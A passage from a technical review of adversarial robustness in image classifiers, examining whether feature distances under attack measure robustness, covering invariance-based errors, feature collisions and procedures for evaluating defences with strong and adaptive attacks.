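| Clean | 0.0% → 88.9% | 0.0% → 10.7% | 0.4% → 0.8% |
| Half adversarial | 88.2% → 89.9% | 7.3% → 10.5% | 9.4% → 13.5% |
| All adversarial | 88.0% → 85.7% | 6.7% → 6.4% | 16.3% → 16.5% |

On MNIST, where the training attack was untargeted and ran for 40 steps, pairing alone did about as well as adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, where the attack was targeted and ran for ten steps, pairing alone achieved almost nothing. The datasets differ in other ways, but further runs on Tiny ImageNet confirmed that adversarial training works better with an untargeted attack. When all the training images were adversarial, pairing made little difference or did slight harm, so it seems mostly to replace adversarial training rather than add to it.

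FARE also seems to depend on the strength of the inner attack. Liu and colleagues retrained FARE and TeCoA on a smaller CLIP encoder, with only two attack steps and a limit of 1/255. FARE averaged 17.4% robust accuracy over ten datasets, and TeCoA averaged 20.9%. In the original experiments, which used ten steps and a limit of 4/255, FARE was slightly ahead on new datasets.

A small feature distance under the training attack does not show whether a gain in robustness is real, so the network must be tested with an attack it was not trained against. That attack must target the whole defence, including any extra tokens and random steps.

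## When small distances come from ignoring real differences

A feature distance can also be small because the network hardly responds to changes, including ones that matter. The constant predictor is the extreme case. Trained networks ignore changes more selectively, but they still give nearly the same features to some pictures of different things, so an attacker can alter what a picture shows without changing the prediction.

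Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore distinguish two kinds of adversarial input. Let O(x) be the label that people would give to x, C(x) the class that the model predicts, and x' a changed version of x within the attack's limit. If the model classifies x correctly, x' is

- a sensitivity-based adversarial input if C(x') ≠ C(x), although O(x') = O(x)
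- an invariance-based adversarial input if C(x') = C(x), although O(x') ≠ O(x)

Robust accuracy counts only sensitivity-based errors, because it compares the model's output on the changed picture with the original label. If an attacker turns a horse into a deer and the model still outputs "horse", robust accuracy counts that output as correct. Feature distance has the same defect, since it is smallest when the features do not change at all, even if the picture now shows a deer.

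### Swapping the content under fixed scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much of a picture a classifier can disregard. They built an invertible network, whose output has as many values as its input, so that one can run it backwards and recover the picture. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these values serve as class scores and the network's prediction ignores the rest. Their attack works as follows:

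1. Run picture A through the network and keep its class scores.
2. Run picture B through the network and keep all the other values.
3. Join the two sets of values and run the network backwards.

The resulting picture looks like B, but the network gives it exactly A's scores for all 1,000 classes. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. Jacobsen and colleagues got nearly the same effect on ResNet-152, which is not invertible, by adjusting one picture until its scores matched another's.

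"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes much of this insensitivity to cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence available. To test this, the researchers added one pixel to each MNIST training picture, in a position that gave away the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training pictures but misclassified 73.8% of pictures without the pixel, although the digits were as legible as before. As a remedy, the researchers trained a second classifier to read the digit from the values that the prediction ignores, and trained the main network to make that impossible. This lowered the invertible network's error without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still poor.

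The content swaps show that completely different pictures can have identical scores. The swaps have no size limit, so they don't measure how a network performs against changes of 8/255.

### Similar features without similar content

The same is true of the features just before the output. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) ran an earlier version of Klabunde and colleagues' search. They changed a picture x₁ until its features nearly matched those of another picture x₂. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the changed picture again tended to look almost identical to x₁.

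Suppose x₁ is a picture of a dog, x₂ is a picture of a bird, and a small change to x₁ gives it nearly the same features as x₂. The changed picture is a sensitivity failure when compared with the dog, because its features moved a long way although the picture barely changed. It is an invariance failure when compared with the bird, because the two pictures look completely different but have nearly the same features. Jacobsen and colleagues make the general point that the same picture can be an error of either kind, depending on which original one compares it with.

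A small feature distance doesn't mean that two pictures have similar content, at least in an ordinary network. Two pictures whose features are 0.1 apart might be two versions of the same dog picture, or a dog and a bird.

Adversarial training makes it much harder to find images that look different but have similar features. When the search for an image with the target's features used a network trained against small L2 attacks, the resulting image looked like the target, as Klabunde's group also found. Engstrom and colleagues then capped how far the search could move from x₁. The ordinary network's features came close to the target's under a small cap, but the robust network's did so only when the cap was far larger than the limit used in training. The search used PGD, which may have missed some closer matches.

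A more recent test gives a more mixed result. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for pictures that keep one class score of a ResNet-50 about the same while changing the activations at an earlier stage as much as possible. They asked 25 people to sort the pictures into 12 categories. People recognised pictures from a network trained against L2 attacks more often than those from the ordinary network, which suggests that what the robust network ignores is closer to what people ignore. But this advantage shrank when the search changed the activations of deeper layers. For a network trained against L-infinity attacks, recognisability stayed high or rose with depth, though those pictures were judged by other robust networks rather than people.

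### Limits larger than the distance between classes

Adversarial training can also cause invariance errors. The argument of Tramèr and colleagues starts from the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label:

ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that O(x + δ) is a valid label other than O(x)

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to x that makes people label it differently. If a defence keeps the prediction constant for all changes up to some ε above ε*(x), the model must get this changed picture wrong because its prediction stays the same. Lowering ε below ε*(x) avoids this error but leaves the model unprotected against larger changes that don't affect how people label the picture.

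In one MNIST example, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Suppose moving the 3 slightly to the left would change 60 pixels. A model required to ignore changes of up to 15 pixels could still misread the shifted 3. Raising the limit to 60 covers the shift, but also requires the model to label the 5 as a 3. No single limit works, because the number of changed pixels does not show whether the digit has changed. Photographs have the same problem. In one ImageNet example, an L2 change of size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

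A distance that always reflected content would have to put every picture with the same label as a picture x closer to x than any picture with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because given the distance and one labelled example per class, one could classify any picture by its nearest example. The proof covers any distance between inputs, including feature distances, so a feature distance that always reflected content would require a feature extractor that had already solved the task.

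### The MNIST experiment

To see whether real defences make these errors, Tramèr and colleagues tried to change the true label of 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, they looked for a similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled both changed and unchanged digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

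The automatic method succeeded on 21% of the digits with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 (76.5/255) and on 37% with a limit of 0.4. Editing by hand with a limit of 0.4 succeeded on 88%. People rarely disagreed about the unchanged digits.

The next table compares each model's usual robust accuracy with how often it gave the new label when a digit had been changed enough that most people labeled it differently. PGD training used a perturbation limit of 0.3. ABS classifies a digit by how well a learned model of each class can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS first converts the image to pure black and white.

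| Model | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agrees with new label, 0.3 | Agrees with new label, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 0% | 14% | 18% |
| PGD training | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The two models with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 never detected that the digit had changed. The samples are small, and ABS agrees with people less often than the undefended network does despite having little L-infinity robustness, so L-infinity robustness is not the only cause of the disagreement. However, in a separate series of PGD-trained networks, agreement with people also fell as the limit used in training increased, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended network.

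Certification did not help either. One model had a proof of at least 87% test accuracy under any change up to 0.4. On all 100 automatically changed digits, its prediction matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63%. On the 50 digits edited by hand, its prediction matched the human label 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the prediction stays the same, which is wrong when the digit itself changes.

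A network can learn this much invariance without losing test accuracy because the data contain shortcuts that are too robust. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which one value is always 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. A second value, 1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign in the tidied-up data used for training and testing. A classifier that uses only the second value is almost perfectly accurate under changes of up to 0.99, even though changing the first value by just over 0.5 flips the true class. They suggest that the number of bright pixels may be such a shortcut for the digit 8 in MNIST. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

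The result concerns predictions, and Tramèr and colleagues note that it "implies nothing about the model's feature layers". A network could give the 3 and the 5 quite different features, and its head could still assign them the same label. But if the network's worst-case feature distance at 0.4 is small, the two digits must have similar features, because both lie within the same limit. Penalizing feature distance at that limit would therefore train the network to give them similar features.

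MNIST is unusual because researchers could already make models robust to very large changes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, most changes leave the label intact. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the label no longer fits about 10% of attacked pictures, which suggests that the best models are getting close to ignoring real differences.

Recent evidence also suggests that robustness at this scale reduces excessive invariance. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. Among CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy tend to have lower-dimensional sets. But the sets for the most robust models still have a dimension of about 250 by one estimate and 150 by another, compared with about 10 and 24 for natural images. This means that even these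 models classify a much wider variety of inputs as horses than just pictures of horses.

### Collisions that no head can repair

When inputs of different classes can reach exactly the same features, a better head cannot help. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, turn this into a limit on what any head could achieve. For two inputs u and v from different classes, they define the smallest attack limit that makes a collision possible:

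ε_g(u, v) = min max( ‖u' − u‖, ‖v' − v‖ ) over all u', v' with g(u') = g(v')

Their example uses two input values and a ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Let u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). An attacker can move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5). Each move has length 5, and after the ReLU both inputs have the features (4, 0). Without the ReLU, the attacker would have to move both inputs to their midpoint, a distance of 6.02 each. The ReLU makes the attack easier because it discards the difference between 0 and −5.

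They repeat this for all pairs and link two inputs if they can collide within the attack limit. For linked inputs, the probabilities that a head classifies each one correctly under attack add up to at most 1. The lowest loss that satisfies all these constraints is a lower bound on the loss of any head. For example, suppose we have ten inputs and find three colliding pairs with no input in common. A head can classify at most one input per pair correctly under attack, so its robust accuracy on the ten inputs is at most 70%.

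If the search misses some collisions, the bound is still valid but makes the feature extractor look better than it is. A variant of PGD missed many, so Bhagoji and colleagues developed a search that solves a series of simpler optimisation problems, one for each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs always has collisions, because some changes to the input cancel out when the layer applies its weights. *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks* (2022) uses this to construct colliding inputs for any activation function.

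Bhagoji and colleagues tested networks on two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, under L2 attacks. In fully connected networks with three layers, the first linear layer already raised the lowest achievable loss, and the ReLU after it raised it significantly more. Feature extractors from adversarially trained networks allowed a lower loss than those from ordinary networks, but training against larger attacks brought diminishing gains and sometimes made a layer worse. Narrower networks also did worse. The networks were very small by current standards, and the search would have to become much faster to handle ImageNet models.

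### One-to-one feature extractors

Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out a gap in this method. If a feature extractor is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always have different features, an attacker can give two inputs the same features only by making the inputs themselves identical. The method therefore rates the extractor as perfectly robust, however badly it arranges the features, because some head could in principle undo the arrangement.

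This matters for image networks, whose middle layers are usually much larger than the input. The first layer of a typical ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture into 65,536. The method attributes all the vulnerability to the layers that reduce the dimension and gives no information about the others.

A guarantee that different inputs have different features is also weak in itself. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) proves that if the smallest distance between the features of any two inputs is m, shifting features by slightly more than m/2 can make two of them coincide. If m is tiny, the extractor is still one-to-one, but a tiny disturbance can erase the difference between two inputs' features.

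Wang and Cullina's remedy is to apply a random linear projection to the features, which reduces them to fewer dimensions, and look for collisions after that. A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the input has two values and only the first determines the class, with u = (−1, 0) and v = (1, 0). One extractor leaves the input unchanged, and another multiplies the second value by 100. Both are one-to-one, so without a projection the smallest attack that causes a collision has size 1 for both. Now project the features onto a single number by adding them up:

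| Feature extractor | Smallest attack without projection | Smallest attack with projection |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 1 | 0.71 |
| (x₁, 100 x₂) | 1 | 0.01 |

The projection shows that the second extractor magnifies the irrelevant value, so a tiny change in that value can cancel the difference between the classes. A trained head might still learn to ignore the second feature, so the new measure describes how well the features suit a head that cannot separate them perfectly. The result also depends on the number of dimensions kept. Wang and Cullina report that the projections give "non-trivial information" about how well each layer's features suit a robust classifier.

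### Comparing the shift with the distance between classes

To tell stable features from features that react to nothing, a clean-adversarial distance needs a companion measure of how far apart the network keeps inputs that really differ. The simplest is the distance between the clean features of inputs from different classes. Dividing one by the other gives

ratio = ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ / ‖g(x) − g(z)‖₂

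where z is the clean input from another class whose features are closest to those of x. Class-layout indicators such as RDI also use distances between classes, but they leave out the attack. For two hypothetical networks, averaging each distance over the test inputs might give:

| Network | Clean to adversarial | Clean to nearest other class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

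Relative to the distance between classes, A is more stable than B, even though B's features move only a quarter as far under attack. An attack moves A's features a tenth of the way to another class but moves B's most of the way, because B gives nearly the same features to every input.

If the worst-case ratio for two inputs x and z is below 0.5, their features cannot collide under attack, because attacks shift each by at most r and the clean features are more than 2r apart. Some head could then classify both correctly under every allowed attack, though the network's own head may not. An average ratio of 0.10 under PGD is encouraging but does not prove that collisions are impossible, since that requires the worst-case shift for each pair of inputs. Unlike the search for exact collisions, the ratio detects when a one-to-one extractor squeezes the classes together. It is undefined (0/0) for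 the constant predictor, so that network no longer gets the best score.

The ratio can still miss the errors in the MNIST experiment, because clean test digits rarely include a 3 and a 5 that differ by only a few pixels. Checking for these errors requires editing some inputs until people label them differently, then measuring how far the features move. Suppose an attack that leaves a 3 looking like a 3 moves its features by 0.5, and an edit of the same size that turns it into a 5 moves them by 0.4. Both distances are small, but the features move less when the digit changes than when it stays the same.

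## How to test a feature distance against attacks

Suppose a developer shows that a network's feature distance fell from 3.0 to 1.5 during training and says that the network is now more robust. The following procedure helps to tell a real improvement from a fall caused by shrinking features or a failing attack:

1. Fix the threat model, the layer and the normalisation before looking at any results.
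2. Measure robust accuracy with strong attacks, including attacks designed for this model.
3. Search separately for the worst-case feature distance.
4. Measure the distance under random noise of the same size.
5. Compare the distance with robust accuracy on models that played no part in choosing the measure.

### Choices to make before measuring

A useless measure can look good if people choose it after seeing the results. Five layers, four norms and three ways of normalising give 60 versions of the feature distance. A measure unrelated to robustness has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four models correctly, so 60 such versions would produce 2.5 correct rankings on average.

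The threat model should say what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. It also says that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Researchers still follow the paper's checklist for testing defences, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). *CÆNL* (2026) notes that an AutoAttack score means little unless it is reported with the norm, the size limit and the image preprocessing.

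The distance should be measured on test images, because a network can be unusually stable on images it was trained on. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks and measured how much an attack on the training images changed each network's output. Networks with smaller changes tended to have a larger gap between training and test robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.45. Part of this correlation comes from ordinary networks, whose outputs change greatly and whose robustness gap is zero because they fail under attack on both training and test images. But among networks trained by the same method, the correlation still averaged −0.35.

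### Measuring robust accuracy

The attack used to measure robust accuracy can change which model comes out ahead. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives scores for public ImageNet models from RobustBench under both a 100-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. For 11 of these models, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points. One Wide ResNet scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while a small transformer scored 46.0% and 43.1%. A feature distance that ranks these two correctly by one attack ranks them wrongly by the other. (The test used 1,000 pictures, so the transformer's lead under AutoAttack is only seven pictures.)

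AutoAttack is a good start, but it is the same for every model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using everything they know about it. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again.

Even developers who try to attack their own defence often do it badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break such defences on their own, called the task hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so it may now be sensible to use an AI agent as an extra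 attacker.

Carlini and colleagues list several checks that can reveal a failing attack:

- Doubling the number of attack steps should not lower accuracy much further.
- A larger perturbation limit should never raise accuracy.
- An attack with no limit should succeed on every picture.
- Attacks that use gradients should do better than attacks that do not.

The third check works because an attacker with no limit can replace the picture with one of another class. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a small ResNet that still had 16% accuracy when the attack could change every pixel by the full 255/255. The network cannot resist such an attack, so the result suggests gradient masking.

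Plotting the loss around a few pictures can help too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for a defence that alters each picture at random before classifying it. The loss surface was full of spikes but became much smoother when the evaluators used the same random alteration every time. This plot was one of two existing tests that would have strongly suggested that the original evaluation was unreliable.

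It is also important to combine attacks picture by picture. If one attack fools a model on 40% of the pictures and another fools it on a different 40%, each leaves 60% accuracy on its own. Together they leave 20%. The number to report is therefore

robust accuracy = average over pictures x of min over attacks a of correct(x, a)

where correct(x, a) is 1 if the model still classifies x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise.

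Carlini and colleagues warn that these checks are neither necessary nor sufficient. A model can pass all of them and still fail against an attack nobody has thought of.

### Attacks that use hidden layers

Most attacks follow the slope of the loss at the output. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, developed an attack that also uses what happens in the hidden layers:

1. Freeze the network and train a small classifier on the output of one hidden block.
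2. At each attack step, follow the slope of a loss that mixes this classifier's scores with the network's own.
3. Whenever the small classifier gets the altered picture wrong, use only the network's own scores.
4. Repeat the attack with different weights for the two sets of scores.
5. Test the altered pictures on the original network.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8/255. Besides TRADES and feature scattering, it includes manifold regularisation, which trains the network to have a smooth loss around each picture, and prototype conformity loss, which restricts the hidden features.

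| Defence | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 69.01% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |
| Prototype conformity loss | 89.16% | 19.42% | 0.28% | 0.03% |

The network with manifold regularisation has almost no robustness, although it looked far more robust than the TRADES network under PGD. The defence that works directly on hidden features is even less robust.

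However, AutoAttack had already exposed both failures without using hidden layers. Across the 20 CIFAR-10 defences tested, LAFEAT lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.3 points more than AutoAttack did. On a network with plain adversarial training, adding the hidden layer to the attack lowered accuracy from 41.21% to 41.05%. Attacks on hidden layers are therefore a modest improvement on AutoAttack for measuring robust accuracy alone.

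Attacks on hidden features matter more for testing a feature distance, since an attack on the output can miss most of the possible feature shift. Yu and colleagues attacked single hidden blocks in seven defended networks, ignoring the output. The resulting images often fooled the whole network, including networks that had resisted PGD. They suggest that hidden features can be unstable around an image even when the loss there is flat. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) had already found that hidden layers were highly vulnerable in networks that looked robust at the input.

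*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which proposed the defence with the spiky loss surface, found more local effects in a separate experiment. The researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the features at each layer of a fixed network. Attacks on early layers mainly changed the predictions of early probes, while attacks on the output mainly changed the predictions of late probes. When an attack made the network output a chosen wrong class, the probability that the probes gave that class rose only in the last few layers.

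The two studies used different networks and attacks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Both give testers a reason to target the layer where they measure the distance. A standard attack may leave the features at a middle layer almost unchanged only because it wasn't designed to change them. Testers also have to check the final prediction, since an attack can greatly change the features at a hidden layer without changing the prediction.

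### The largest shift and the noise control

To search for the worst-case feature distance, the tester runs PGD to maximise the distance itself, from several random starting points. A similar change of target made a large difference in matrix factorisation, which splits data into a few component parts. *LaFA* (Vu, Nebgen and colleagues, 2024) showed that attacking the error in the features works well there, while attacking the usual loss is ineffective.

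The search can fail like any other attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attacks on models known to be weak, so the tester should also run the search on an ordinary network of the same architecture. If it finds only small shifts there too, the search is probably at fault. For each picture, the tester should keep the largest shift that any attack found, because an attack on the loss sometimes finds a larger one than the search does.

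If this largest shift far exceeds the developer's distance, that distance does not show that the features are stable. Only robust accuracy, or a bound that includes the head, can show whether the model is fragile.

The noise control should use noise about as large as the attack's perturbation. PGD under an L-infinity limit pushes most pixel values to the limit, so noise that moves every value up or down at random by exactly the limit is the fairer comparison. Its L2 norm is about 1.7 times that of noise drawn uniformly from the whole allowed range.

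Suppose the distance under attack fell from 3.0 to 1.5, and the distance under noise fell from 0.30 to 0.15. The attack still moves the features ten times as far as noise does. Most likely, either all the features shrank by half, which normalisation should correct, or the network now responds less to every kind of change. The second could be good or bad, so the tester should also check whether the distance between classes halved.

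If the distance under noise stayed at 0.30, shrinking features cannot explain the fall in the distance under attack. Either the network resists attacks better, or the attack no longer finds the harmful changes. If a separate search still finds a shift of 2.9, the second explanation is more likely.

Random noise can also serve as a crude attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per picture. If one of them fools the model on a picture where PGD failed, PGD is not working properly. Finding no such change is only weak evidence of robustness, because failures can be very rare. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

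### How pooling models can mislead

After these measurements, the tester can compare the feature distance with robust accuracy across models. In the following invented example, four models had standard training and four had adversarial training.

| Training | Feature distance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 4% |
| Standard | 9 | 3% |
| Standard | 8 | 2% |
| Standard | 7 | 1% |
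| Adversarial | 4 | 54% |
| Adversarial | 3 | 53% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 52% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 51% |

Across all eight models, the correlation between distance and robust accuracy is about −0.92, so models with smaller distances tend to be more robust. Within each group, however, the correlation is +1, so the model with the larger distance is always more robust. Ranking the models from smallest to largest distance therefore separates the two groups correctly but reverses the order of robustness within each. Someone who chose the model with the smallest distance would pick the one with a distance of 1, which is the least robust of the four adversarially trained models.

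Using ranks instead of raw values reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The rank correlation over all eight models is −0.52. The distance orders 16 of the 28 pairs of models correctly, and each of those 16 pairs has one model with standard training and one with adversarial training.

Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when groups are combined, occurs with real networks. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) analysed about 150 image models from a contest to predict test accuracy on ordinary pictures. One measure was the average logarithm of the layers' spectral norms, which in theory should be smaller in models that generalise better. In one of the contest's two tasks, this average was smaller in the better models when Martin and Mahoney combined networks of all depths, but it tended to be larger in the better models among networks of the same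 depth.

Kim and colleagues found related problems with measures of robustness. One measure, how far a network's weights can change before its accuracy on adversarial inputs drops noticeably, had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the robust gap. They attribute this correlation to the measure's ability to separate robust networks from non-robust ones. Pooling different kinds of networks can also hide a real relation. A measure of class boundary thickness had almost no correlation with the gap across all the networks, but a strong one among those with plain adversarial training.

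Researchers should calculate the correlation between feature distance and robustness separately for each architecture and training method, and report the worst group as well as the average. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested many predictors of ordinary generalisation and found that averages had hidden some of the predictors' failures. None of the predictors worked in every setting.

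The measure also has to be tested on new models. If a developer used 20 networks to choose the layer and norm, a good correlation on the same 20 networks is weak evidence. The developer should freeze the measure and try it on others, such as public models from RobustBench. The test should include many models of realistic size, as *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) argues for measures of generalisation.

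The test set has to be large enough to detect the differences between the models. At a robust accuracy of about 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 pictures and 0.5 with 10,000. The one-point differences in the invented example would be hard to establish with 1,000 pictures, even if all models were tested on the same ones.

### A test of three other diagnostics

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared three diagnostics of a PGD attack with robust accuracy. It did not test feature distances, but it shows what such a comparison involves and how easily it can go wrong. The study trained three small networks with two convolutional layers each on Fashion-MNIST, one normally and two adversarially with L-infinity limits of 0.1 and 0.2 (25.5/255 and 51/255). Durgule measured robust accuracy with 20 PGD steps and three random starts.

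| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For 3,000 correctly classified pictures per model, Durgule recorded the loss after each step, the similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the prediction first changed.

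A fair test of whether average loss shows robustness would compare loss and accuracy at the same attack limit. Durgule concludes that average loss is not a reliable sign of robustness because the two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, ending only 0.052 apart, while their robust accuracy at a limit of 0.2 differed by 60 points. But the loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the models' accuracy differed by only 2.3 points, so one would expect the curves to be similar.

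Durgule's detailed results show a large difference between the models' gradient patterns, although the abstract also describes these as similar. At the first step, the average cosine similarity was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The model trained at 0.2 had less steady gradients but was far more robust at 0.2, so robustness does not require steady gradients.

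The step at which the attack succeeded separated the models most clearly. The attack usually fooled the ordinary model at the first step. It fooled the model trained at 0.1 at widely varying steps, and on many pictures it failed to fool the model trained at 0.2 within 20 steps. This diagnostic had an advantage over the other two because it is close to robust accuracy. The share of pictures on which the attack fails at every step is the accuracy under that attack. A feature distance is not tied to robust accuracy in this way, so a correlation between the two would be more informative.

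### What each use requires

The evidence needed depends on what the distance is used for. Locating the layer where an attack takes effect, for example, does not require comparing models. Linear probes trained on clean features, as in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, can provide an independent check because they show at which layer the attacked image starts to look like another class.

| Use | Evidence needed | Result that would refute the claim |
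|---|---|---|
| Proving robustness | For each input, a proven upper bound on the worst-case feature distance that is smaller than the distance to the nearest class boundary | An allowed change that alters the prediction, or that moves the features further than the bound |
| Ranking models | On new models, a smaller distance goes with higher robust accuracy within each architecture and training method | No correlation or a reversed one within the groups, however strong the pooled correlation |
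| Monitoring training | In new training runs, the distance falls when robust accuracy rises, under attacks not used in training | The distance falls while robust accuracy stays the same or falls, or both rise together |
| Locating the layer where an attack takes effect | The distance jumps at that layer under several attacks but not under equal noise, and probes begin to fail there | Probes already fail at an earlier layer, noise causes the same jump, or the location changes with each attack |
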